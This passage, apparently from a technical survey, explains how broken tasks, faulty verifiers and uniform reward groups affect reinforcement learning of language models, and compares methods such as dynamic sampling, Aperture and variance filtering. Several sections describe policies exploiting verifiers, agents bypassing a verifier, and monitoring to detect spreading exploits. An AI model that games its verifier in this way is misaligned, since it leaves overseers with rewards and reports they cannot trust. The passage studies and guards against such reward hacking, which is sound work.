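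Agreement between attempts doesn't prove that the reference answer is wrong, however. In one materials-science task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 to convert a value from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹, when they should have multiplied. A model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts, so four matching answers from one model are much weaker evidence than four people reaching the same answer separately. Agreement is a good reason to check the reference answer, but not enough to reject it without checking.

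### Why often-failed tasks are so often broken

A task that a model never solves is more likely to be broken if the model is strong. Suppose a collection has 900 sound tasks and 100 broken ones that no correct solution can pass. A weak model never solves 450 of the sound tasks, so 100 of its 550 unsolved tasks, or 18%, are broken. A stronger model fails only 45 of the sound tasks but still fails all 100 broken ones, so 69% of its unsolved tasks are broken.

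OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selected because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in the tests or the problem description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The tests for 35.5% required implementation details that the description didn't mention, and those for 18.8% checked for additional functions. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

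One problem asks for a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A valid fix that uses another name fails with an import error. Another problem describes only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but its tests check all three.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. That amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit didn't measure how many of the other 362 have faults. Before the audit, three experts had already screened each of the benchmark's 1,699 candidate problems.

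A pass doesn't prove that a task is fair, either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. The model had probably learned about the parameter in training.

#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date as 8 July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share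 of broken tasks at about 30%.

This figure includes more than impossible tasks, because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. A policy trained on such tasks would get rewards from many of them, and some of those rewards would be wrong.

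#### The same pattern in training data

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration of faults in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* Models from two families compared each requirement in the tests with the written issue. For every suspicious requirement, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes.

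Qwen3.5-9B failed 77 of 512 sampled tasks on all eight attempts, and 57 of those 77 (74%) had such a test. Among tasks the model sometimes solved, the share was 20%. With human labels from another research team, the shares were 61% and 21%, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the judgment of language models.

Repairing the tasks is a more direct test. The researchers added the missing requirement to the issue and left the tests almost unchanged. The model then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its average on unrepaired tasks didn't change when they measured it again. In one case, adding one sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

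The Terminal-Bench audit found fewer broken tasks. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues took the 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly and put each through a series of checks:

| Finding | Tasks | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution fails | 14 | Repair the task |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | 8 | Fix the setup and test again |
| Agents can pass only by bypassing the verifier | 4 | Redesign or exclude |
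| Not enough evidence of a working solution | 21 | Gather more |
| Reference solution passes and no other fault appears | 78 | Keep as a candidate hard task |

Many of the 78 remaining tasks may be broken in ways these checks can't detect. Every SWE-Gym task also has a reference solution that passes, because the collection requires it, yet more than half of the tasks reject other correct fixes. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that their label doesn't establish that the verifier accepts all valid solutions. Only 25 of the 78 tasks have at least two recorded runs of the reference solution.

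### Discard or investigate?

The simplest policy is to drop every task that a strong model can't solve. Reflection did this with command-line tasks for Beam. Each task's reference solution first had to earn full marks in all five runs, and a do-nothing script had to earn zero in all five. A strong model then attempted the task up to k times, and Reflection discarded the task if every attempt failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible or badly specified, but calls the rule a practical filter.

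The filter also removes the hardest valid tasks. If the strong model solves a task 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that four attempts will all fail, and a 44% chance that 16 will. With 16 attempts, the filter would almost always keep a task that the model solves half the time.

How much this loss matters depends on how strong the policy is relative to the model used for filtering. A much weaker policy would probably get only zeros on the discarded tasks anyway, at least at first. If the two are about equally strong, the discarded tasks are the ones that might still produce mixed groups late in training. A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to filter with, so its filter can't distinguish a broken task from one just beyond what current models can solve.

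Investigation saves some of these tasks, but it takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues made 588 attempts to repair a task, and only 184 produced a version that passed the audit again without revealing the solution. They removed the tasks they couldn't repair, as the simpler policy would have done. Reflection started with several million candidates and kept nearly one million, so it could lose some good ones and still have plenty. A team with a few hundred handmade tasks has more reason to examine each failure.

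The bigger weakness of discarding is that it misses broken tasks that the model occasionally solves. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. In the original set, flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11% of groups and almost never produced an update. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved made up a fifth of the mixed-reward groups. These tasks reward correct fixes that happen to match an unstated detail and penalize other correct fixes.

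Replacing all the never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved left 97 flawed tasks in the set. Models trained on this set had an average score across two benchmarks no higher than that of models trained on the original tasks. Training on a set of audited tasks with the same spread of difficulty raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description, so most of the gain presumably came from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

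Some tasks that the untrained model never solved passed the audit. In the runs on the original tasks, the model later earned some reward on these tasks, but the never-solved tasks that the audit had found flawed stayed unsolved. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to solve tasks it never solved before training, and that the audit identified the tasks worth keeping.

Reflection combined the two policies for Beam. In software engineering, it also used judging models to examine groups with no successes and decide whether the cause was real difficulty, missing requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure. For mathematics and science, it removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, since a wrong answer key is a likely explanation. This comparison can find faults that a check for zero pass rates would miss, because the weak model may sometimes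 give the same wrong answer as the key.

### Tasks that the model solves occasionally but never learns

An occasional success proves that a reward is possible, but the policy may still not learn the task. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that three small models solved less than 10% of the time before training. They called a problem unlearnable if the policy produced some correct rollouts during training but its pass rate was still below 10% when performance on other problems had levelled off. They repeated each run three times and counted a problem as unlearnable or learned only if all three runs agreed:

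| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

To test whether some problems were unlearnable because correct rollouts were too rare, the researchers gave every problem one correct rollout and seven wrong ones per update, reusing old successes where necessary. The unlearnable problems still didn't improve. The gap also remained with groups of 64 rollouts, supervised training on correct solutions, looser clipping, or no KL penalty.

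Chen and colleagues then compared the gradients from correct rollouts on different problems. The gradients for unlearnable problems pointed in different directions from those for the rest of the data, so progress on other problems didn't carry over to them. A judging model also rated the reasoning in these rollouts as worse, even though the final answers were right. In one example, the model treated a three-dimensional region as a square and made further errors but still arrived at the correct volume of 32, so reinforcing that rollout would do little to teach the model to calculate volumes.

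The researchers conclude that the models represent these problems poorly and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this. Training on similar problems or on simpler parts of the same problem made little difference. Further pretraining on selected data made the gradients for hard problems more like those for other problems, but the comparison did not test whether the models could then learn the hard ones.

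Some unlearnable problems may have wrong answer keys. A rollout that matches a wrong key must contain an error, so, like a lucky guess, it would combine poor reasoning with an unusual gradient. The study covers only mathematics and models with at most 3 billion parameters, and its 10% threshold is arbitrary. With longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while performance on other problems fell, which suggests memorization. One success in a few dozen attempts isn't enough to show an environment designer that a task will be useful.

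### Difficulty bands set before training

Designers often try to avoid both extremes by adjusting tasks until a test model's average score falls within a chosen range. The target in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* was 0.60 to 0.75 for a mid-tier model, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.676. An early version of the environment leaked answers through the prompts, so a simple keyword search scored 1.000. After the designers fixed the leak, the search scored 0.296.

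The policy in the experiments was a different model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It scored 0.31 on the hard tasks before training and 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning, so it started below the band and was above it when the main reinforcement learning run began.

A pass-rate band can't carry over from one model to another because a pass rate depends on both the model and the task. Suppose a mid-tier model solves a task 67.5% of the time, which is odds of about 2 to 1. About 4% of its groups of eight attempts will be uniform. A weaker model with a tenth of those odds has a pass rate of 17%, and 22% of its groups will be uniform. A stronger model with ten times the odds has a pass rate of 95%, and 69% of its groups will be uniform. Changing the time limit, the tools or the allowed output length can also shift the same model's pass rate.

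The mean score can also hide a lack of variation within groups, as it did for the mathematics problems that Yoo and colleagues sampled. If every attempt succeeds on two thirds of an environment's tasks and fails on the other third, the mean score is 0.67, which is inside the target band, but the scores within each group are identical. The same problem arises when all attempts at a task receive the same partial score.

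After the supervised stage, the model got full marks on all three test attempts at 40 of the 200 hard tasks, and the same partial score on all three attempts at another 95. Reinforcement learning then raised the average score by only 0.22 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. The designers suspect that the repeated errors left GRPO with little to learn from, but they haven't tested this directly, and the run lasted only 60 steps. They had set the band for the base model without considering which errors would remain after fine-tuning. For the next version, they propose adding tasks on which the fine-tuned model's errors vary between attempts.

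## How can training keep rewards varied as the model improves?

A difficulty band set before training soon goes out of date, because every update changes the pass rates. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success by ten on each of four tasks:

| Pass rate before | Mixed groups of eight | Pass rate after | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 9.2% | 53.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 52.6% | 99.2% |
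| 50% | 99.2% | 90.9% | 53.3% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 8.5% |

The average share of mixed groups barely changes, from 55% to 54%, but a different task is now the most useful and the easiest one provides almost no training signal. A task can also stop providing signal if the policy forgets how to solve it and fails every attempt. A trainer can respond by choosing different tasks, changing the existing ones, sampling rollouts differently, or changing how rewards turn into updates.

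### Choosing tasks

The best-known method is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*, an openly published training system. They noticed that the number of problems with only correct answers kept rising during training, so fewer problems in each batch provided a training signal. Their program samples a group of 16 answers to each problem, discards the group if the answers are all correct or all wrong, and draws more problems until the batch is full. If half of all groups contain both correct and wrong answers, the program has to generate two groups, on average, for each one it keeps.

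The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME problems, four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. The last eight-point gain is large, but they tested dynamic sampling only as the final addition, so its effect without the other changes is unknown. AIME has 30 problems a year, so eight points is about two and a half problems.

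Yu and colleagues report that the extra rollouts did not noticeably lengthen training. Every processor in their system waits for the longest answers to finish, so extra short answers add little time. The run also needed fewer steps. Extra rollouts would add more time in a system that keeps its processors busy.

Dynamic sampling identifies a uniform group only after the model has generated the answers in it. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that problems that give no signal in one pass through the data usually give none in the next few passes. Its method, selective rollouts, therefore skips such problems before generating any answers.

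#### Predicting which tasks will become useful

Both methods rely on how the policy has performed so far. Aperture, the method that Ellison and colleagues propose, instead uses a short trial run to predict which problems will produce mixed groups later:

1. Train a copy of the model on 512 randomly chosen problems for six passes, with the same settings as the main run.
2. Sample four answers to every problem from the original model and four from the trained copy, and estimate the two pass rates, p₀ and p₁.
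3. Score each problem and sample high-scoring problems more often in the main run.

The score is the probability of a mixed group at p₁, multiplied by the drop in the probability of an all-wrong group:

s = [1 − p₁^G − (1 − p₁)^G] × [(1 − p₀)^G − (1 − p₁)^G]

The score is zero if the pass rate fell. With groups of eight, a problem whose pass rate goes from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.41. A problem that goes from 0.55 to 0.92 scores only 0.001, although its pass rate rose by more. Its groups were rarely all wrong before and will soon be all correct. A quarter of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all problems, so every problem can still be sampled.

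Ellison and colleagues compared the three methods on 17,398 mathematics problems, using Qwen3-1.7B and three runs per method:

| Method | Mixed groups | Average accuracy | Groups generated per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice of problems | 45.8% | 37.7% | 1.00 |
| Dynamic sampling | 47.1% | 38.5% | 1.48 |
| Selective rollouts | 53.3% | 38.2% | 0.90 |
| Aperture | 60.7% | 39.5% | 1.02 |
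| Aperture with dynamic sampling | 62.8% | 40.1% | 1.23 |
| Aperture with selective rollouts | 64.1% | 39.8% | 0.93 |

The share of mixed groups barely rises in the dynamic sampling row because it is calculated over all sampled groups, including those later discarded. Dynamic sampling added 0.8 points here, compared with eight in *DAPO*. The two experiments use different models, benchmarks and other settings. They also handle uniform groups differently. Ellison and colleagues sample the same problem again, up to four more times, while *DAPO* moves on to new problems.

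The paper's figure for how much generation dynamic sampling requires also looks too low. Dynamic sampling generates five groups for each problem it drops and gets one mixed group from each problem it keeps. If 47.1% of all generated groups are mixed, it must generate at least 1.73 groups per problem on average.

Aperture's gain of 1.8 points is modest but larger than the differences between runs of the same method. The three uniform runs scored between 36.9% and 38.3%, and the three Aperture runs between 39.2% and 39.7%. The trial run and the two rounds of scoring add 14.7% to the number of rollouts. Aperture reached the best accuracy of the uniform runs after 68.5% of training, so it needed about 17% fewer rollouts to reach that accuracy, counting these extra rollouts.

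Ellison and colleagues also tested whether the score is more informative than the starting pass rate alone. They divided the problems into thirds by starting pass rate, split each third into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, and trained a separate model on each half. In the hardest third, the model trained on the high-scoring half reached 40.1% accuracy and the other model reached 32.8%, although the two halves had the same average starting pass rate. Models trained on the high-scoring halves also did better in the other two thirds and on logic puzzles.

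The predictions go out of date during training. By the end, the original scores had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with scores recalculated from the current policy. The predictions also transfer poorly between subjects. On logic puzzles, uniform sampling reached 17.1%, compared with 17.6% after a trial run on mathematics and 18.5% after a trial run on the puzzles themselves. When the model could already solve nearly all the problems, Aperture lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.9%.

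### Keeping only the most varied groups

Dynamic sampling treats all mixed groups alike, whether one attempt in sixteen succeeds or eight do. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues instead rank the tasks in each step by the variance of their rewards. They keep enough of the highest-variance tasks to account for a chosen fraction of the total variance and leave the rest out of the update.

Suppose a step contains eight groups of eight attempts, with 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 8 successes. The first three groups have variances of 0.25, 0.19 and 0.11, and the other five have none. A filter set to 90% of the total variance keeps all three mixed groups, while one set to 75% keeps only the first two. As more groups become uniform, the filter keeps fewer groups.

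The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B with 128 rollouts per step. The table gives the highest success rate in each setting, first without filtering and then with it. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. MetaMathQA contains math questions that the model may retry. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
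|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

Most of the changes are positive, but the large ones come from two games, and mainly from PPO. For GRPO, the paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points, but the four changes in the GRPO row average 2.4. Unfiltered PPO reached 12.9% on Sokoban in one comparison and 15.6% in another with apparently the same settings, so a difference of a point or two is little evidence of a real effect.

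#### Reversing the filter

If reward variance really is what makes a group useful, training on the least varied groups should work badly. Wang and colleagues tested this on Sokoban by sorting the tasks in each step into quarters by variance and training four models, each on one quarter only:

| Quarter used for training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% |
| Second | 19.5% |
| Third | 10.7% |
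| Lowest variance | 11.0% |

This is stronger evidence than comparing a filter with no filter, because all four models trained on the same number of groups. The model trained on the highest quarter used only two tasks per step and still did better than the unfiltered runs, which used all eight. The models trained on the bottom two quarters did about equally well, although the paper describes a steady decline from the first quarter to the last. Both quarters had variances near zero, so this fits the theory well enough.

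Discarding individual rollouts worked less well than discarding tasks. Keeping all eight tasks but only the rollouts with the most extreme rewards gave a success rate of 16.8%, compared with 23.6% for the task filter.

The filter works only if the tasks differ in reward variance. Wang and colleagues suggest checking this in advance by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' variances by the mean of those variances. The ratio was 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. It was 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where filtering lowered success by 5 points, presumably because all the tasks were about equally useful and the filter only threw data away. This is only a rule of thumb, since it is based on three settings.

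Reward variance must also reflect what the policy did. In Frozen Lake, the researchers varied how often the agent slipped at random. Filtering helped when up to half of the moves were random, but it stopped helping at 80% and above, where luck determined much of the reward.

### Changing the tasks

A program that generates problems can make them harder as the policy improves. *RLVE* (Zeng et al.) does this in 400 environments, each with its own difficulty scale. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list.

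Each environment starts at level 0 and draws problems evenly from a range of levels. The program records how often the policy succeeds at the top level. Once it has enough attempts, it adds the next level if the accuracy is at least 90%. When the range exceeds a fixed width, the program drops the lowest level. The range only moves upward, so a policy that later gets worse keeps receiving the harder problems.

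Zeng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and multiplication separately, using either adjustable difficulty or a fixed range of levels. With a fixed range of 0 to 1, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero because the policy had mastered every level in the range. With a range of 0 to 100, some groups stayed mixed, but far fewer than with adjustable difficulty, and the policy learned less. A fixed range of 0 to 20 did about as well as adjustable difficulty on test problems from the same levels, but a designer would rarely know the right range in advance.

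Choosing a fixed range of difficulty levels becomes impractical with many environments. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 environments, the policies had reached level 12 in some and were still at level 0 in others. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave lower accuracy on unseen environments for all four models tested.

The paper's most striking result is less direct evidence for adjustable difficulty. Researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from continued training on the old data with more than three times the compute. But the new environments also supplied new kinds of problems, and the researchers' tests showed that adding environments improved results, so the variety of problems may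 explain part of the gain.

The researchers wrote all 400 environments by hand. They had tried using language models, but these often produced ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators or fragile verifiers.

#### Hints

A trainer can make a fixed problem easier by adding a hint, such as the first steps of a solution. If a hint raises the pass rate from 1% to 30%, the share of eight-attempt groups containing both passes and failures rises from 8% to 94%. The policy must eventually solve the problem without help, so the hints have to become shorter or disappear as it improves. They must also leave part of the problem unsolved, because otherwise the policy can learn only to copy the answer from the prompt.

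In a related approach, *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adds material from a stronger teacher model to the prompt when every attempt has failed. *LatentRevise*, by Guo, Han and colleagues, uses the correct answer to revise a failed attempt. Other methods return to supervised fine-tuning for only the hardest problems, training the policy directly on the teacher's solutions.

One of these, ReLIFT, had no consistent advantage over RL-ZVP, a method without a teacher that is described below. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* compares them on two small Qwen3.5 models. RL-ZVP scored higher on text and video benchmarks and ReLIFT scored higher on image benchmarks, in each case by at most 1.1 points.

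### Changing how rollouts are sampled

A trainer can also keep the same tasks but give some of them more rollouts. AERO, for example, gives extra rollouts to problems that the policy has so far failed. Ellison and colleagues mention another method, TRACE, which divides a budget of rollouts among the steps of a search agent's work.

The best division depends on what the trainer wants to maximize. Take two tasks with pass rates of 50% and 5% and a total of 16 rollouts. The last column gives the expected sum of squared distances from the group mean, a measure of the total signal:

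| Rollouts on the 50% task | Rollouts on the 5% task | Expected mixed groups | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1.18 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.33 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.37 | 1.68 |

Moving rollouts to the hard task slightly increases the number of mixed groups but reduces the total signal. A trainer who maximized only the total signal would therefore neglect hard tasks altogether. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues for giving more weight to tasks with few or no successes, and reports that this particularly helps when training from scratch. However, weighting can't help a group with no successes unless the baseline comes from outside the group, because otherwise the group's advantages are all zero.

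#### Making rollouts differ

Steering later rollouts away from what earlier ones tried may make a group more likely to include both successes and failures. But this can't help much on hard tasks, because if each rollout still succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G contains any success is at most G × p. For a group of eight at a pass rate of 5%, that limit is 40%, and independent rollouts already reach 34%. At 1%, the limit is 8% and independent rollouts reach 7.7%. The possible gain is larger at 20%, where independent rollouts give a mixed group 83% of the time and an ideal scheme could do so every time.

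Correlated rollouts also complicate the baseline. The baseline subtracted from a rollout's reward should not depend on that rollout, but each rollout now influences the rewards of the others.

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, so it changes the pass rate as well as the variety of outputs. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for each problem according to its past results, so that problems that have stopped giving mixed groups can give them again. The paper reports higher accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. This might work on solved problems because a little randomness will cause some attempts to fail, but it helps on unsolved problems only if correct solutions are among the policy's less likely outputs. On NarrativeQA, as described earlier, higher temperatures lowered the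 reward.

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of variety. In their early runs, the answers within some groups became nearly identical. They traced this to clipping, which limits probability increases more for rare tokens than for common ones, so they raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability. Answers then stayed more varied, and the AIME score rose from 36% to 38%.

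### Changing the reward or the update

Partial credit can give different rewards to attempts that all fail. If a coding task has four tests and the reward is the share that pass, an attempt that passes one test earns 0.25 and an attempt that passes three earns 0.75. Credit for progress also helped in the experiment with generated websites described earlier.

The policy may learn to collect the partial credit and stop there. Suppose the original code passes three of the four tests, so an attempt that changes nothing earns 0.75. An attempted repair succeeds 20% of the time and earns 1, and otherwise it breaks something and earns 0.25. Its average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, which is below 0.75, so training will discourage repairs. If the reward were given only for passing every test, attempted repairs would average 0.2 and doing nothing would earn 0. A designer can avoid this problem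 by giving credit only for passing tests that failed at the start, and only if the others still pass.

GRPO also exaggerates small differences in partial credit, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *DAPO*, for example, a wrong answer earns −1, and answers longer than 16,384 tokens lose up to one more point. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and two of them lose an extra 0.5 for length, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. Six correct answers and two wrong ones would get the same advantages if there were no length penalty. Dynamic sampling would drop the all-wrong group because it counts correct answers, but a filter based on reward variance would keep it.

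#### Learning from uniform groups

In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le and colleagues (2025) propose RL-ZVP, which draws a training signal from uniform groups instead of making their rewards vary. It uses ordinary GRPO for mixed groups and gives uniform groups a positive advantage if all the answers are correct and a negative one if all are wrong. The size of the advantage at each token depends on the policy's entropy, or its uncertainty about the next token, on the theory that uncertain tokens are more likely to mark the decisions that mattered. On six mathematics benchmarks, *No Prompt Left Behind* reports higher average accuracy with RL-ZVP than with GRPO for Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

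However, uncertainty is only a rough guide to which tokens were right. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces it with a measure intended to reflect how likely each token is to be correct. When models were trained only on groups whose ordinary advantages were all zero, the newer method scored 3.2% higher on average, which suggests that how a trainer weights the tokens in these groups matters. LENS, a third method that doesn't use a teacher, penalizes wrong answers more heavily when the policy was confident in them.

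Like any baseline from outside the group, these methods can teach the policy little from eight wrong answers.

### What a faulty verifier does to each method

All of these methods use the verifier's verdicts to decide what is useful, so an error can mislead them about the task as well as about the rollout:

| Method | If the verifier rejects every correct answer | If the policy can exploit the verifier |
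|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Generates groups and discards them | Keeps the task until nearly every rollout uses the exploit |
| Selective rollouts | Skips the task, possibly even after a repair | Skips the task once the exploit has spread |
| Aperture | Gives the task a low score | Gives a high score if the exploit begins to spread in the trial run |
| Variance filter | Drops the task | Favours the task most when half the rollouts use the exploit |
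| Adjustable difficulty | Stays at the same level | Raises the level although the policy has learned nothing |
| Updates from uniform groups | Lowers the probability of correct answers | Keeps reinforcing the exploit after it has spread |

Resampling cannot produce varied rewards on a task whose verifier rejects every answer, including correct ones. At best, the trainer stops generating rollouts for that task. Ordinary GRPO ignores the all-zero groups, whereas a method such as RL-ZVP, which learns from uniform groups, would train the policy away from the right answer. Such methods therefore need the most reliable verdicts, because they have no contrast between rollouts to learn from.

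Even a modest rate of false negatives can stop adjustable difficulty from increasing. If a verifier rejects more than 10% of correct answers at random, even a perfect policy will average below the 90% needed to move up a level, and can advance only by luck. Some of the rule-based checkers mentioned earlier reject 14% of correct answers. *RLVE* avoids most of these errors by checking answers with programs written for each environment.

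Hints can make a task harmful when its verifier is wrong. Suppose the reference solution and the verifier share a mistake, so the verifier accepts only a wrong answer that the policy never gives. Without hints, every attempt fails, so the task gives no training signal and does no damage. A hint taken from the reference solution leads some attempts to the wrong answer. The verifier rewards only those attempts, so training makes the policy more likely to give the wrong answer.

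Partial credit requires more checks per task, and any of them can be wrong. If each of ten checks has a 2% chance of being faulty, and the faults are independent, about 18% of tasks contain at least one faulty check. A faulty check may do little harm when a group's attempts also differ on other checks, but when it is the only check on which they differ, it determines the whole update.

Yu and colleagues reduced verifier errors before training by rewriting their problems so that every answer is an integer, which can be checked by exact match. For a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6, the new version says the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. A language model did the rewriting, though, and any mistake it made would produce a wrong answer key.

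### What to monitor during training

The overall share of mixed groups says little about individual tasks, so a trainer should record all-zero and all-one groups separately for each task. The sequence of results often narrows down the cause:

| Results over time | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One task gives only zeros from the start | Too hard, broken, or a verifier that rejects correct answers | Reference solution and failed attempts |
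| One task goes from mixed to all ones | Learned or exploited | Accepted attempts |
| One task goes from all ones to all zeros | Forgotten, or a change in the environment | Older successful attempts, graded again |
| Many tasks go to all ones within a few steps | Shared exploit | Features that the accepted attempts have in common |
| Many tasks go to all zeros within a few steps | Infrastructure failure or collapse of the policy | Error logs and a few full attempts |

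Results from several groups can be combined if the policy hasn't changed much between them. For example, four all-zero groups of eight put a 95% upper bound of 9% on the observed pass rate.

To detect changes in the verifier, the trainer can save a few hundred rollouts with known verdicts and regrade them at regular intervals. If a verdict changes, the cause must be the verifier or something it depends on, such as an updated judging model or software library. The saved rollouts won't reveal new exploits, because older versions of the policy produced them.

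Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on their training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on other problems, which they attribute to overfitting. Besides reward, they track answer length and the policy's entropy. Wang and colleagues tested for template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning no longer depends on its task. Their test gave a warning before performance fell, but correctly formatted output did not show whether the reasoning had collapsed.

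Developers should periodically test the model on tasks outside the training set, using a trusted verifier that is too slow or expensive to run at every step. If the training reward rises while this test score stays flat or falls, the model is either overfitting or exploiting the training verifier. The test needs enough tasks to show this. With 200 tasks and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a small decline would be indistinguishable from chance.

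People also need to keep auditing the current policy's rollouts. If 2% of accepted rollouts are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong rollout. The sample should give extra weight to tasks where every rollout has recently started receiving a reward of 1, since a spreading exploit will appear there first. Auditors should also examine rejected rollouts, because the verifier may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.
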